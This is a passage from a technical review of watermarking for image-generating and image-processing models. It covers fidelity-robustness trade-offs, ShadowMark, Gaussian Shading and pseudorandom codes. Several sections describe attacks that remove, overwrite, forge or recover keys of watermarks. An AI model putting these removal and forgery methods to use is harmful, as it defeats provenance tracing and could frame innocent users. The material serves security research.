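The first shield has a gap because it doesn't alter replies with an NCC below 0.96. Its derivation assumes that the attacker starts from an intact mark, so it doesn't cover images whose mark has already been damaged by compression or regeneration. The published tests applied compression and noise to D's replies, not to the marked images.

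The shields also give no protection against attacks that bypass D. An and colleagues say this about removers trained on practice systems, and it applies equally to regeneration, JPEG compression and their own attack through the model's interface. The practice-trained removers had already erased Zhang's marks as effectively as the remover with access to D, so an attacker who encounters a shield has little reason to keep querying D.

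### A second mark over the first

A thief who can't remove a mark, or doesn't want to, can add another. With the extra training described earlier, Zhang's extraction network can still extract the owner's logo, but the thief's network can extract the second logo. Without that training, a small classifier recognised the owner's logo in all, 36% or none of the images, depending on the second logo. Zhang and colleagues conclude that settling the dispute requires a watermarking protocol, meaning rules outside the image for deciding whose claim to accept.

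An attacker with access to D's outputs can also train the removal network to make D return a different logo instead of a blank. In the 2024 study, D then returned the attacker's logo from every image, at 32 to 34 dB. Without access to D's outputs, the replacement never worked, and the attempt destroyed both logos. The owner could argue that any other logo is a sign of tampering because D was trained to return only one, but the judge would have to trust the owner's account of the training.

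Abud and colleagues tested overwriting more widely, using 26 methods for watermarking finished images to attack 32 watermarks. Some watermarks that survive ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to a second watermark, so robustness to compression or cropping does not show that a watermark will survive overwriting.

Attackers can also forge a watermark, putting an owner's mark on a picture the owner's model did not make. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports an attack that needs only one marked picture and no access to the detector, and that can forge the mark of any method that marks finished images. A rival could use it to plant false evidence, and a real thief could claim that the mark on a stolen model's outputs was forged.

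If the owner deposited the watermark and the extraction network with a third party, the dated record would show whose claim is older. The owner can also produce the host model's outputs without either watermark. A thief who only added a second watermark can't, because the thief's images still contain the owner's. This test fails if the thief removed the first watermark before adding the second.

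## How much robustness does higher fidelity cost?

To survive twice as much noise, the simplest kind of mark must be twice as strong, which lowers PSNR by 6 dB. Trained networks follow this rule only loosely. Most experiments on box-free marks measure fidelity and robustness at only one setting, so they don't show how much robustness is lost as fidelity increases.

### The price for an idealised mark

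Suppose the owner gives each bit its own n pixel values and a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, c₁ to cₙ. To write a 1, the owner adds a · cᵢ to each value, and to write a 0, subtracts it. The reader multiplies each received value by its cᵢ and averages the results, a procedure called correlation. Since cᵢ² = 1, the average is

r = ±a + average of (cᵢ · noiseᵢ)

The noise includes whatever an attacker adds and whatever remains of the picture itself. If the noise values are independent, with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. The reader gets the bit wrong when this average outweighs a, so

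bit error rate = Q(a√n / σ)

where Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. Every pixel value changes by exactly a, so PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/a).

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a payload of 512 bits leaves n = 384 values per bit. At a PSNR of 49.82 dB, a is 0.82 levels. With noise of σ = 20, the ratio is 0.82 × 19.6 / 20, or about 0.81, and Q(0.81) is about 21%. The table repeats the calculation for a stronger mark and a smaller payload.

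| Payload | Values per bit | PSNR | Bit error rate | Average number of wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 384 | 49.82 dB | 21% | 107 |
| 512 bits | 384 | 43.21 dB | 4% | 22 |
| 64 bits | 3,072 | 49.82 dB | 1.1% | 0.7 |
| 64 bits | 3,072 | 43.21 dB | about 1 in 2 million | almost none |

Cutting the payload to an eighth reduces errors as much as making the mark √8 (about 2.8) times stronger, which would lower PSNR by 9 dB. To keep errors at 1%, PSNR must drop to about 40.6 dB for the 512-bit mark but can stay at 49.7 dB for the 64-bit mark.

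A high error rate doesn't make a long mark useless, because some of the bits can serve as error correction. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) derives a similar normal-tail formula for another kind of mark and converts the error rate p into a capacity, the number of bits that an ideal error-correcting code could deliver:

capacity = number of bits · (1 − h(p))

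where h(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). By this formula, the 512 unreliable bits at 49.82 dB are worth about 132 reliable ones, and the 64 more reliable bits only about 58. Real codes of this length would deliver less.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SpreadMark*, prove a related bound for a mark in which every bit covers the whole image:

P(bit error) ≤ exp(−α²d² / (2KB²))

Here α is the strength of the mark, d the number of pixels, K the number of bits, and B the overall size of the attacker's change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Noise of size σ at every pixel gives B = σ√d. The exponent then becomes −½(α√(d/K)/σ)², which contains the same ratio as the Q formula, with d/K in place of n. The proof assumes the attacker's change is independent of the secret patterns, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has estimated them from marked images.

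The worked example is an illustration and does not predict how any real system will perform. JPEG compression, for instance, removes fine detail selectively, so the damage to the mark depends on where it is placed as well as how strong it is. An embedding network also adapts the mark to each picture. Li and colleagues describe a classical method that does this, informed coding, which gives each message a pool of possible codes and uses the one that distorts the picture least. Informed coding can raise the payload considerably without losing robustness, so a clever design is not bound by the formula.

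### What the λ experiment measured

The two PSNR values in the example come from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained their 2021 design on X-rays with five values of λ, the weight on reading the mark. The typical errors in the table follow from PSNR.

| λ | PSNR | SSIM | Typical error (levels) | NCC | Marks read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.82 dB | 0.998 | 0.8 | 0.9998 | 100% |
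| 0.5 | 48.44 dB | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.9998 | 100% |
| 1 | 47.29 dB | 0.996 | 1.1 | 0.9999 | 100% |
| 2 | 45.12 dB | 0.993 | 1.4 | 0.9999 | 100% |
| 10 | 43.21 dB | 0.984 | 1.8 | 0.9999 | 100% |

Raising λ a hundredfold slightly more than doubled the typical error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is not sensitive to λ, which is fair for reading the watermark from unaltered images. But the table can show only the loss of fidelity, not any gain in robustness, because reading was already perfect at the lowest λ and none of these images had been compressed, blurred or copied.

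By this formula, such a test can easily miss a real difference. With σ = 2 instead of 20, even the 512-bit mark at 49.82 dB would misread fewer than one bit in a trillion, so both ends of the range would score 100%. The difference between 21% and 4% appears only under heavy noise. The test set was also small, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3% even if all 100 images pass.

Zhang and colleagues report no surrogate models for the other values of λ, where the mark's strength could matter most. Learning the mark lowers a surrogate's squared error by about 0.7 at the lowest λ and 3.1 at the highest, a more than fourfold increase. It is unknown whether this larger reduction makes surrogates more likely to learn the mark.

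### Several marks in one network

Zhang's version for ten logos lowered PSNR on the X-rays from 47.76 to 41.87 dB with the IEEE logo and from 46.36 to 41.67 dB with the flower. In this case, Zhang and colleagues did test surrogates. The table gives the share of surrogate images that passed the NCC test for the surrogates where the results differed most.

| Surrogate | IEEE, one logo | IEEE, ten logos | Flower, one logo | Flower, ten logos |
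|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, L2 | 93% | 89% | 73% | 94% |
| 9 residual blocks, L2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 97% |
| 16 residual blocks, L2 | 100% | 94% | 89% | 97% |
| U-Net, perceptual and adversarial | 71% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Both marks had become stronger, but in most of these copies the flower survived better and the IEEE logo survived worse. Payload alone is unlikely to explain the loss of almost 6 dB, since a choice among ten logos carries only 3.3 bits. The networks probably lost fidelity because they had to learn ten different pictures rather than one. An owner who needs several marks therefore loses fidelity and may not gain robustness.

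### Varying the strength and the attack together

Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, come closer to measuring the slope. They divide a 256-by-256 image into square blocks and embed one bit in each, using a network that changes only the brightness. Since the marked image is the original plus a change, they can multiply that change by any factor after training. For a 64-bit mark, a factor of 1.5 lowered PSNR by 3.5 dB. The last column shows the error rate that the correlation formula predicts at the higher strength, given the measured rate at factor 1.

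| Attack | Errors at factor 1 | Errors at factor 1.5 | Predicted at factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 11.1% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 28.8% | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| H.264 video compression | 29.9% | 26.2% | 21.4% |

The stronger mark produced less than half of the predicted improvement. The error rates are high throughout because Bistroń and Piotrowski trained these networks without simulated attacks, so a commercial system should have lower ones.

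Making the mark even stronger eventually increases errors. On unaltered images, doubling the strength raised errors from 0.01% to 1.5% at 64 bits. At 16,384 bits, multiplying it by 1.25 raised them from 0.06% to 2.7%. Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that stronger changes push pixel values outside the valid range, where the excess is cut off. An extraction network trained at only one strength may also misread others. An owner with a very large payload therefore can't make the mark more robust by turning up the strength of a finished system.

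Their results also show why a single σ cannot represent every attack. Halving an image's brightness and cropping it to half its area both leave a PSNR of about 12.2 dB, but halving the brightness caused errors in 0.01% of the watermark's bits, while cropping caused errors in 49% because it moves the blocks away from the positions where the extraction network reads them. Across 31 attacks, the rank correlation between damage to the image and damage to the watermark was −0.06, or practically none.

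Fine-tuning the extraction network on JPEG images while the embedding network was frozen raised the share of bits misread at quality 75 from 28.8% to 39.5%. Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that the embedding network has to provide robustness to compression, with some loss of image quality. This doesn't hold for every threat, since Zhang's proxy stage made the mark readable in copies without changing the embedding network, and so without reducing fidelity. The difference may be that copies keep a trace that compression destroys.

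Song and colleagues covered a wider range of strengths. They trained a 30-bit mark for images of 128 by 128 pixels at settings from 24 to 38 dB, a fivefold change in typical error.

| Attack | Bit accuracy at 24 dB | Bit accuracy at 38 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsification (simplifies the image's features) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary distortions | 0.84 | 0.74 |
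| Changes computed from the extraction network's gradients | 0.86 | 0.10 |

Higher fidelity did not reduce robustness to sparsification, but it removed nearly all robustness to an attacker with the gradients, who can drive accuracy below 0.5 by pushing bits toward the wrong value. Song and colleagues also varied how much this attacker could change each pixel. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a fidelity of 24 dB, the detector still found at least 98% of marks at the largest limit they tried, 0.10 on their scale. At 30 dB, detection had failed by the time the limit reached 0.06.

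Two of their other results depart from the correlation formula. When they enlarged the images from 64 to 256 pixels across, bit accuracy after regeneration fell from 0.93 to 0.57, although more pixels per bit should help. When they raised the payload from 16 to 64 bits, accuracy after regeneration hardly changed, but the share of marks detected rose from 33% to 99%. The same accuracy is stronger evidence of a mark when the string is longer. At least 12 of 16 bits match by chance about 4% of the time, but at least 48 of 64 match less than once in ten thousand. So a larger payload doesn't always reduce robustness if the owner only needs to detect the mark.

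Differences between designs can matter more than the trade-off within one design. Four older methods that Song and colleagues retrained had a PSNR of about 24 dB, and the detector found 22 to 61% of their marks after regeneration. *SpreadMark* reached 77% at 30 dB, so its marks were both fainter and more robust. However, each result comes from a single training run, and *SpreadMark* did poorly against blur and cropping.

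Testing a narrow range of settings can make the loss of robustness look negligible. When *VeriOrigin* (2026), a system for tracing images and locating edits, lowers its embedding strength by 10%, PSNR rises by 0.92 dB and payload recovery gets only slightly worse. That gain is almost exactly what the PSNR formula gives for a 10% smaller change to the image, and such a small reduction provides little evidence of how larger reductions would affect robustness.

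These experiments apply fairly directly to box-free marks from a separate embedding network, because that network also changes a finished picture. But neither Bistroń and Piotrowski nor Song and colleagues train surrogate models, so they don't measure how much protection against copying is lost at higher fidelity. They also don't cover self-watermarked models, for which the noise experiment on StyleGAN2 remains the closest evidence.

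The owner of a commercial service can also choose which pictures to mark. Gowal and colleagues report that requiring high quality on certain difficult images lowers SynthID's overall robustness, and that leaving some content unmarked can significantly improve the trade-off. However, nobody can trace the unmarked pictures.

### What trigger-based marks add

Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, tested five trigger-based methods on classifiers of small photographs. They used 200 triggers of four kinds: images with added noise, images with overlaid text, unrelated pictures of house numbers, and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. They then trained copies of each marked model on the labels it gave to its own training images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network,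 when all triggers shared one label. The unmarked network's accuracy was 87.9%.

| Method | Accuracy of marked model | Noise triggers recognised by copy | Text | Unrelated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 87.5–87.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| ROWBACK | 85.3–85.6% | 0% | 6.5% | 42% | 26% |
| Certified | 86.5–87.4% | 0% | 4.5% | 30.5% | 14% |
| EWE | 82.1–82.3% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 69% | 65% |
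| APP | 87.6–88.0% | 0% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 12.5% |

Losing fidelity is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust mark. EWE makes the model use similar internal features for triggers and ordinary images, so that a copy learns both. It reduced accuracy by more than five points and survived copying best. ROWBACK also lost accuracy, but on unrelated triggers it did barely better than APP, which lost almost none. On a vision transformer, another type of network, copies recognised 96.5% of APP's unrelated triggers, although the marked model was slightly more accurate than the unmarked one.

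Ngo and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked models at three learning rates, with higher rates moving the weights further. No method's mark consistently lasted longest. Triggers that all shared one label usually lasted longer than triggers with different labels, which fits the idea that a simpler mark is easier to keep.

The percentages don't apply to box-free marks, because a point of classification accuracy has no equivalent in decibels and trigger responses don't appear in ordinary outputs. Retraining a fine-tuned classifier on its original data, without the triggers, sometimes restored the mark completely. This result probably doesn't apply either, because training a self-watermarked image model on the original clean data weakens or erases the mark. Evaluating box-free marks still requires testing several methods at several attack strengths, since the ranking changed with both.

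### How to measure the price properly

A proper test would start from one host model and one set of images, and vary only the strength of the mark. The owner could do this as follows:

1. Train the embedding and extraction networks at five or more values of λ, with the same payload and the same simulated attacks, and repeat each training run from several random starting points. Without the repeats, half a decibel of chance variation could pass for an effect.
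2. Separately, take one trained system and scale the difference between its marked and unmarked images. Changing λ can alter the pattern of the mark as well as its strength, and this comparison would tell the two effects apart.
3. For each system, set the threshold on unmarked images so that all have the same false-alarm rate.
4. Apply each attack at several strengths, from one that every mark survives to one that none does, and record how much it damages the picture.
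5. Train new surrogates at every setting, with and without cropping and rotation, and report how well they do the original task.
6. Repeat the whole test with a different payload.

Bistroń and Piotrowski fix the exact parameter of every attack and give each image the same random noise in every comparison. They also record whether the networks were trained on each attack, only on a different strength of it, or not on it at all. The difference between the last two cases matters because strong blur is not an entirely new attack for a watermark trained against mild blur.

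The attacker needs a quality limit too. Yao and colleagues point out that someone who overwrites a mark in a network's weights can make the new mark as strong as they like and need not match the strength of the owner's. Similarly, an attacker with no limit could replace a marked image with a grey square. One measure of fidelity may also not be enough. Abud and colleagues plotted four measures of quality against average error rate for many marks. The measures ranked the marks in broadly similar ways, but CLIP-IQA, which rates an image without comparing it to the original, differed notably from the others.

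The owner should plot a separate curve for each attack, because an average would hide the contrast that Song and colleagues found between sparsification and gradient attacks. Each curve would show, for every level of PSNR, the strongest attack at which the verifier still accepts, say, 90% of marked images. For added noise, the owner could compare the curve's slope with the formula's 6 dB per doubling. If PSNR fell by less than 6 dB for each doubling of the tolerated noise, robustness would require a smaller loss of fidelity than the simple model predicts.

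## Can a watermark avoid the trade-off?

Researchers claim that two kinds of design protect images or models without reducing fidelity. ShadowMark does not change the host model or its ordinary outputs, and produces the mark only in response to a secret key. Other methods hide the mark in the random noise an image generator starts from, so that marked images are as good and as varied as unmarked ones.

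### A mark that appears only for the right key

ShadowMark is the method that An and colleagues propose in *NWaaS*. They freeze the host model M and train two networks around it. A key generator G turns a secret key k, usually a list of 256 numbers, into an input for M. An extraction network D then turns M's output into the mark:

m̂ = D(M(G(k)))

Ordinary inputs bypass both networks, so a customer who sends in x gets back exactly M(x).

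An and colleagues first considered a simpler design without the key generator, in which D learns to return the mark from M's ordinary outputs. They tested it with OneRestore, a network that repairs damaged photographs. On a photograph like those in the training data, D found the mark only after OneRestore had processed it, as intended. But D also gave false positives, finding the mark in other kinds of images that OneRestore had never processed.

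The full design has three losses, where k′ is a wrong key and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

correct key = (D(M(G(k))) − m)²

wrong key = 1 / ((D(M(G(k′))) − m)² + ε)

ordinary input = 1 / ((D(M(x)) − m)² + ε)

Training adjusts G and D to minimise the sum. The last two losses push D's output away from the mark, and they use reciprocals to limit the benefit of pushing it further. If the distance were subtracted instead, training could lower the total without limit by moving these outputs ever further from the mark, and would neglect the correct key. With a reciprocal, the benefit shrinks as the distance grows. Raising the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 90, but raising it from 1 to 1.1 lowers it by only 0.09.

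The owner verifies the original model with the usual NCC threshold of 0.95. For a suspected copy S, the looser rule mentioned earlier is

NCC(D(S(G(k))), m) − NCC(D(S(G(k′))), m) > 0.5

The subtraction guards against an extraction network that returns something like the mark for any key.

### How well the key works

An and colleagues ran 16 experiments, and the NCC was 0.99 in 15 of them. In the other, which used OneRestore, it was 0.86, which fails their own test even though the extracted picture still resembles the word "COPYRIGHT". The 16 experiments cover only eight host models, because six experiments use AODnet, which removes haze from photographs, and four use the same GAN with different marks.

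AODnet has about 2,000 parameters, while the key generators around it have 13 to 42 million, so G and D might produce the mark with almost any host model between them. An and colleagues tested this for OneRestore by replacing it with other models and using the correct key.

| Model between G and D | NCC |
|---|---|
| The protected version (epoch 80) | 0.866 |
| Same training run, epochs 0, 10 and 30 | 0.13–0.23 |
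| Same training run, epochs 40 to 70 and 90 | 0.56–0.68 |
| OneRestore trained independently on other data | 0.458 |

The host model clearly matters. An and colleagues also say that the score of 0.458 firmly rules out false positives, but one model can't show that. They also don't report the wrong-key score that the test for copies requires. If a wrong key scored close to zero on the independent model, the difference between the two scores would be about 0.46, just below the threshold of 0.5.

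They suggest that the raised scores of the late checkpoints could help an owner trace leaked intermediate versions. But these scores are only 0.10 to 0.22 above the unrelated model's, and all fail the 0.95 test.

Ten more epochs of training lowered the NCC from 0.866 to 0.559, so an owner who updates the model would probably have to retrain G and D each time. A thief who has the weights might weaken the mark in the same way by fine-tuning. An and colleagues don't test this because they assume that the model stays behind an API.

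### Does it identify copies?

An and colleagues trained a working surrogate in 12 of the experiments, and the test identified 10 of these surrogates, with differences of 0.60 to 0.88. The surrogates often had a very different design from the host. A convolutional U-Net that copied OneRestore, a transformer, reached a difference of 0.84, so with the correct key it probably matched the mark better than any of OneRestore's own neighbouring checkpoints did. This supports the explanation that a surrogate picks up the response to the key by imitating the host's behaviour, whatever the surrogate's architecture.

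Both failures involved the GAN, which generates handwritten digits, and they differed from the successes only in the mark used. The difference was 0.88 for plain pink and 0.60 for the word "COPYRIGHT", but 0.10 for a black-and-white pattern and 0.04 for a picture of peppers. With the black-and-white pattern, wrong keys also produced high-contrast images that resembled the mark. The picture of peppers was apparently too complex for the copy to learn. An and colleagues recommend logos or text of moderate complexity, although plain pink, the simplest mark, had the best score.

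The paper justifies its threshold of 0.5 by noting that the successful copies all scored 0.60 or more. But it reports no scores for models that are not copies, which are also needed to estimate how often the test would accuse an innocent party.

There was no valid copying test for the other four models, which were Stable Diffusion, the style-transfer network LinearTransfer, MAT (which fills in missing parts of pictures) and SwinIR (which enlarges them). An and colleagues count a theft as feasible only if the surrogate works reasonably well and takes fewer resources to build than a model trained from scratch. Their surrogates of these four models failed at least one of these conditions. The ten successes therefore come from only four host models, none of them a modern text-to-image generator.

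An and colleagues also tried to guess the key at random. None of the million guesses in each experiment produced the mark, which puts the true success rate below about 3 in a million. Keys very close to the real one can also work, but in 256 dimensions they make up a tiny share of the space. Random guessing is a weak attack, though. The design lets the public see D's output, so an attacker could change a guess slightly, keep the change if the output moves closer to the mark, and repeat. An and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and checking them for suspicious patterns.

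### What ShadowMark gives up

An and colleagues say that ShadowMark eliminates the trade-off between fidelity and robustness. They are right about fidelity, because the host model's weights and ordinary outputs do not change. But the ordinary outputs carry no mark, and the third loss trains D not to detect one in them, so the owner cannot trace a picture from the service if it turns up on a website. An and colleagues write that compression, noise and regeneration are "completely ineffective" against ShadowMark, but only because the pictures contain no mark to remove.

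Verification also requires sending a secret input to the suspect model, so ShadowMark works like a black-box watermark. An and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the operator of a copy an easy defence. The verification inputs look like noise or abstract art, so the operator can reject anything that doesn't look like a photograph. Blurring or compressing every input might also destroy the response.

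The ShadowMark paper proposes developing verification inputs that look like natural images. This could be difficult because D currently benefits from the contrast between G's strange images and ordinary ones. As the two become more alike, the first and third losses become harder to satisfy together. ShadowMark has perfect fidelity, but its robustness against an operator who filters queries is untested and probably poor.

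If a method leaves the host model unchanged, the model contains no evidence of who came first. A thief with a working copy could train another key generator and extraction network around it and claim to be the owner. The real owner would again need a dated record, in this case of G, D and the key.

An and colleagues cite two other methods from 2025 with similar aims, a nonintrusive watermark for CycleGAN and PlugMark, a plug-in for diffusion models.

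### Hiding a mark in the starting noise

A diffusion model begins each picture with random numbers. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws 16,384 of them from a normal distribution, and different numbers give different pictures for the same prompt. The service has to start from some set of numbers anyway, so it can choose a set that carries a message.

A lossless mark depends on this freedom. A deraining network has only one output for each photograph, so any marked version differs from what the customer should have received. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) points out that anyone can tell a fixed image from a modified version of it. Marks in the starting noise therefore don't help the owners of the image-processing models for which Zhang and colleagues designed box-free watermarking.

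Tree-Ring, the earliest of these methods, puts a pattern of rings into the noise's frequency spectrum. The noise is then no longer normally distributed, which can affect the pictures. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, avoid this by changing only how the service chooses the signs of the numbers:

1. The service repeats a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers.
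2. A stream cipher with a secret key scrambles these bits so that they look random.
3. For each scrambled bit, the service draws a negative number if the bit is 0 and a positive number if it is 1.
4. The generator turns the numbers into a picture as usual.

For the third step, the service draws u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

z = Φ⁻¹((u + bit) / 2)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point of the normal distribution. If u is 0.5, for example, z is −0.67 for a 0 and 0.67 for a 1.

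To read the message, the verifier runs the generator approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, unscrambles the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if 30% of the signs are wrong, independently of each other, the chance of misreading any given bit is below one in a thousand.

The scrambled bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the distribution of each number is

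p(z) = ½ · p(z | 0) + ½ · p(z | 1) = f(z)

where f is the ordinary normal distribution. The generator therefore receives the same kind of noise as before and produces the same kind of pictures. This is what it means to preserve the output distribution. It does not mean that a marked picture resembles some unmarked twin.

Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 25.20 with the watermark and 25.23 without it, a difference well within random variation. They then tested the watermark against nine kinds of alteration, including JPEG compression at quality 25, heavy blur and cropping. The table shows how bit accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2.1 depends on the length of the message.

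| Message | Copies of each bit | Bit accuracy, unaltered | Bit accuracy, average after alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.1% | 73.0% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| 64 bits | 256 | 100% | 99.6% |

Payload still trades off against robustness, but neither reduces image quality if the service uses the cipher correctly, a condition that turned out to be important.

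### One picture or many

The proof for Gaussian Shading compares one marked picture with one unmarked picture. If the service uses the same cipher key and message for every picture, they all start from the same sign pattern, out of 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible ones. Each picture looks normal, but the collection is less varied than a collection of unmarked pictures would be. When Gunn and colleagues used one fixed key to generate pictures of a red rose breaking through a block of ice, the flower appeared in the same place every time.

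They also measured FID for several marks, using captions from the standard photo collection COCO and prompts people wrote for Stable Diffusion. For the captions, FID compares the marked pictures with real photographs, and for the prompts, it compares them with unmarked pictures from the same generator.

| Mark | FID, COCO captions | FID, Stable Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 63.5 |
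| Pseudorandom code (their own) | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 |
| Gaussian Shading, fixed key | 77.9 | 69.9 |

The results for Gaussian Shading differ from those of its inventors because the two groups tested different things. According to *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), the cipher should get a new key or nonce (a number used only once) for every picture. The inventors' published code does this, but their paper does not explain it clearly, so other researchers reused one key. Reusing it also lets an attacker learn the common pattern from a set of marked pictures.

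For a given key and message, Gaussian Shading's noise has an infinite divergence from ordinary noise. The divergence disappears when each picture gets a new random key, which is how the method can still preserve the distribution.

FID doesn't always reveal a reused key. In *Gaussian Shading++*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also fixed the cipher in their tests and measured an FID of 25.15 with the mark and 25.23 without it. A more direct test is to generate many pictures from one prompt and compare them with each other. When Gunn and colleagues did this, the Gaussian Shading pictures were significantly more alike than unmarked ones.

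If the key changes every time, the verifier has to know which key belongs to the picture or try every key the service has ever used. Each additional key it tries is another chance of a false match.

### A code that looks random

Gunn and colleagues solve the key problem with a pseudorandom error-correcting code, or PRC, a cryptographic tool that Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. It produces a fresh, random-looking string of signs for every picture, yet one fixed key is enough to recognise them all. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) says these codes were designed to overcome a trade-off between undetectability and robustness in earlier watermarks.

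Undetectability is a stronger requirement than preserving the distribution of a single picture. For any efficient program A that can request as many pictures as it likes,

| Pr[A says "marked" when the service marks its pictures] − Pr[A says "marked" when it does not] |

must be negligibly small. Computing FID or a diversity score is also an efficient program, so no such measure can reveal a loss of quality if the requirement holds.

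The secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check names t positions in the string, and a marked string is built so that the bits at those positions add up to an even number. (The service also flips about 2% of the bits on purpose and adds a fixed secret string, so that the checks are hard to discover.) A random string passes half of the checks. If a share p of the signs is wrong, a marked string passes each check with probability

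½ · (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ)

The following table shows this calculation for 16,000 checks, roughly the number that Gunn and colleagues use. The chance columns show how many standard deviations each result is above that of a random string.

| Wrong signs | Checks passed, t = 3 | Above chance | Checks passed, t = 7 | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 81% | 78 | 66% | 41 |
| 20% | 61% | 27 | 51% | 3.5 |
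| 30% | 53% | 8 | 50% | 0.2 |

The top row shows the error rate that a later study measured on unaltered pictures. When 30% of the signs are wrong, the mark is still obvious with t = 3 but gone with t = 7. The actual detector does somewhat better than this because it gives more weight to numbers far from zero, whose signs are more reliable.

Gunn and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. The owner chooses a rate F, and any image made independently of the key is detected as watermarked with probability at most F. Logo marks, which are detected using NCC thresholds, have no comparable guarantee.

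To test undetectability, they trained a classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It did no better than guessing on new pictures, although it learned to recognise every other mark they tried. In most of their robustness tests t was 3, and no attack pushed detection below 99% while keeping FID under 70. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered detection to 94% but left the pictures visibly blurred. The mark carried 512 bits robustly, and up to 2,500 if nobody altered the picture.

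### What undetectability costs

Raising t makes the watermark harder to detect without the key but less robust. An attacker without the key can search for a valid check in about n^(t−1) steps, where n is 16,384. That is about 270 million steps for t = 3, which an ordinary computer can manage, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for t = 7. Gunn and colleagues recommend t = 7 for cryptographic undetectability but claim only that the detector then works on unaltered pictures. They warn against using the scheme in its current form where undetectability is critical.

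In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found faster attacks on a version whose key is partly public, so that anyone can add the mark but only the owner can read it. With t = 3 on Stable Diffusion, they recovered part of the secret key every time and recognised 93% of marked pictures with no false alarms. With t = 4, the recovery worked for 79% of keys, and they recognised 66% of marked pictures with 4% false alarms.

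They also removed the mark from 67% of pictures without changing any pixel by more than 8 levels, and from 96% with a limit of 16 levels. These attacks can't be used in the same form against a service that keeps the whole key secret, as Gunn and colleagues intend.

Wang and colleagues propose a safer way to generate keys, which fixes one of the weaknesses. Raising t helps against another weakness but reduces error correction. Reaching 128-bit security, the usual cryptographic standard, would require a string of more than 16 million signs, but the largest starting noise they consider has about 65,000. They still think the method may be practical for images, with weaker guarantees.

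Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared three 256-bit marks at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Their method, Gaussian Shading++, fills half of the starting noise with a pseudorandom code that carries a fresh 32-bit seed. This seed and a fixed private key are used together to scramble an ordinary Gaussian Shading message in the other half.

| Alteration | Gaussian Shading, fixed key | Gaussian Shading++ | Pseudorandom code |
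|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| Blur | 100% | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Noise | 100% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| Median filter | 100% | 96.4% | 88.6% |

Gaussian Shading, the mark that is easiest to detect without the key, was also the most robust. Its lead was larger when Yang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pictures with autoencoders, a form of regeneration. Gaussian Shading survived, while the other two marks did poorly. In Gaussian Shading++, a misread seed makes the whole message unreadable.

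Part of the pseudorandom code's disadvantage comes from the test settings. Customers can choose a guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, and the verifier doesn't know their choice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a scale of 7.5 to generate pictures and 3 to read the watermark, and found that the pseudorandom code is very sensitive to such a mismatch. Gunn and colleagues had generated their pictures at 3. The mismatch is realistic, but testing with it may overstate how much robustness is lost by making a watermark undetectable.

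Gaussian Shading++ has its own weakness, which is its short seed. Its security proof assumes that seeds practically never repeat, but with 32-bit seeds, a set of about 77,000 pictures will probably include two with the same seed. If those two also carry the same message, half of their starting noise will have identical signs. A longer seed would fix this but would probably be harder to recover from an altered picture.

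### Forged pictures and public checks

Someone who can estimate a picture's starting noise can also reuse it. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a customer's harmless picture, recovers its noise and uses that noise with a new prompt to generate a harmful picture. The service then traces the harmful picture to the customer, because the attacker has left the mark intact. Yang and colleagues conclude that the operator has to keep the model's weights secret.

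An attacker may need only a model similar to the original generator to forge its watermark. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used other versions of Stable Diffusion to forge marks from version 2.1. The forgery succeeded 89% of the time with version 1.4 and 94% with version 2.0, but never with SD-XL, whose design is substantially different.

They then replaced most of the message with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the operator can create. The success rate of forgery fell to 48% with version 1.4, because the forged pictures had more wrong bits and a signature tolerates none, but it was still 83% with version 2.0. This intolerance of errors also makes genuine pictures harder to trace once they have been altered. With the signature, the service could trace only 16% of pictures after blurring, compared with 98% without it, and 72% after JPEG compression, compared with 97%.

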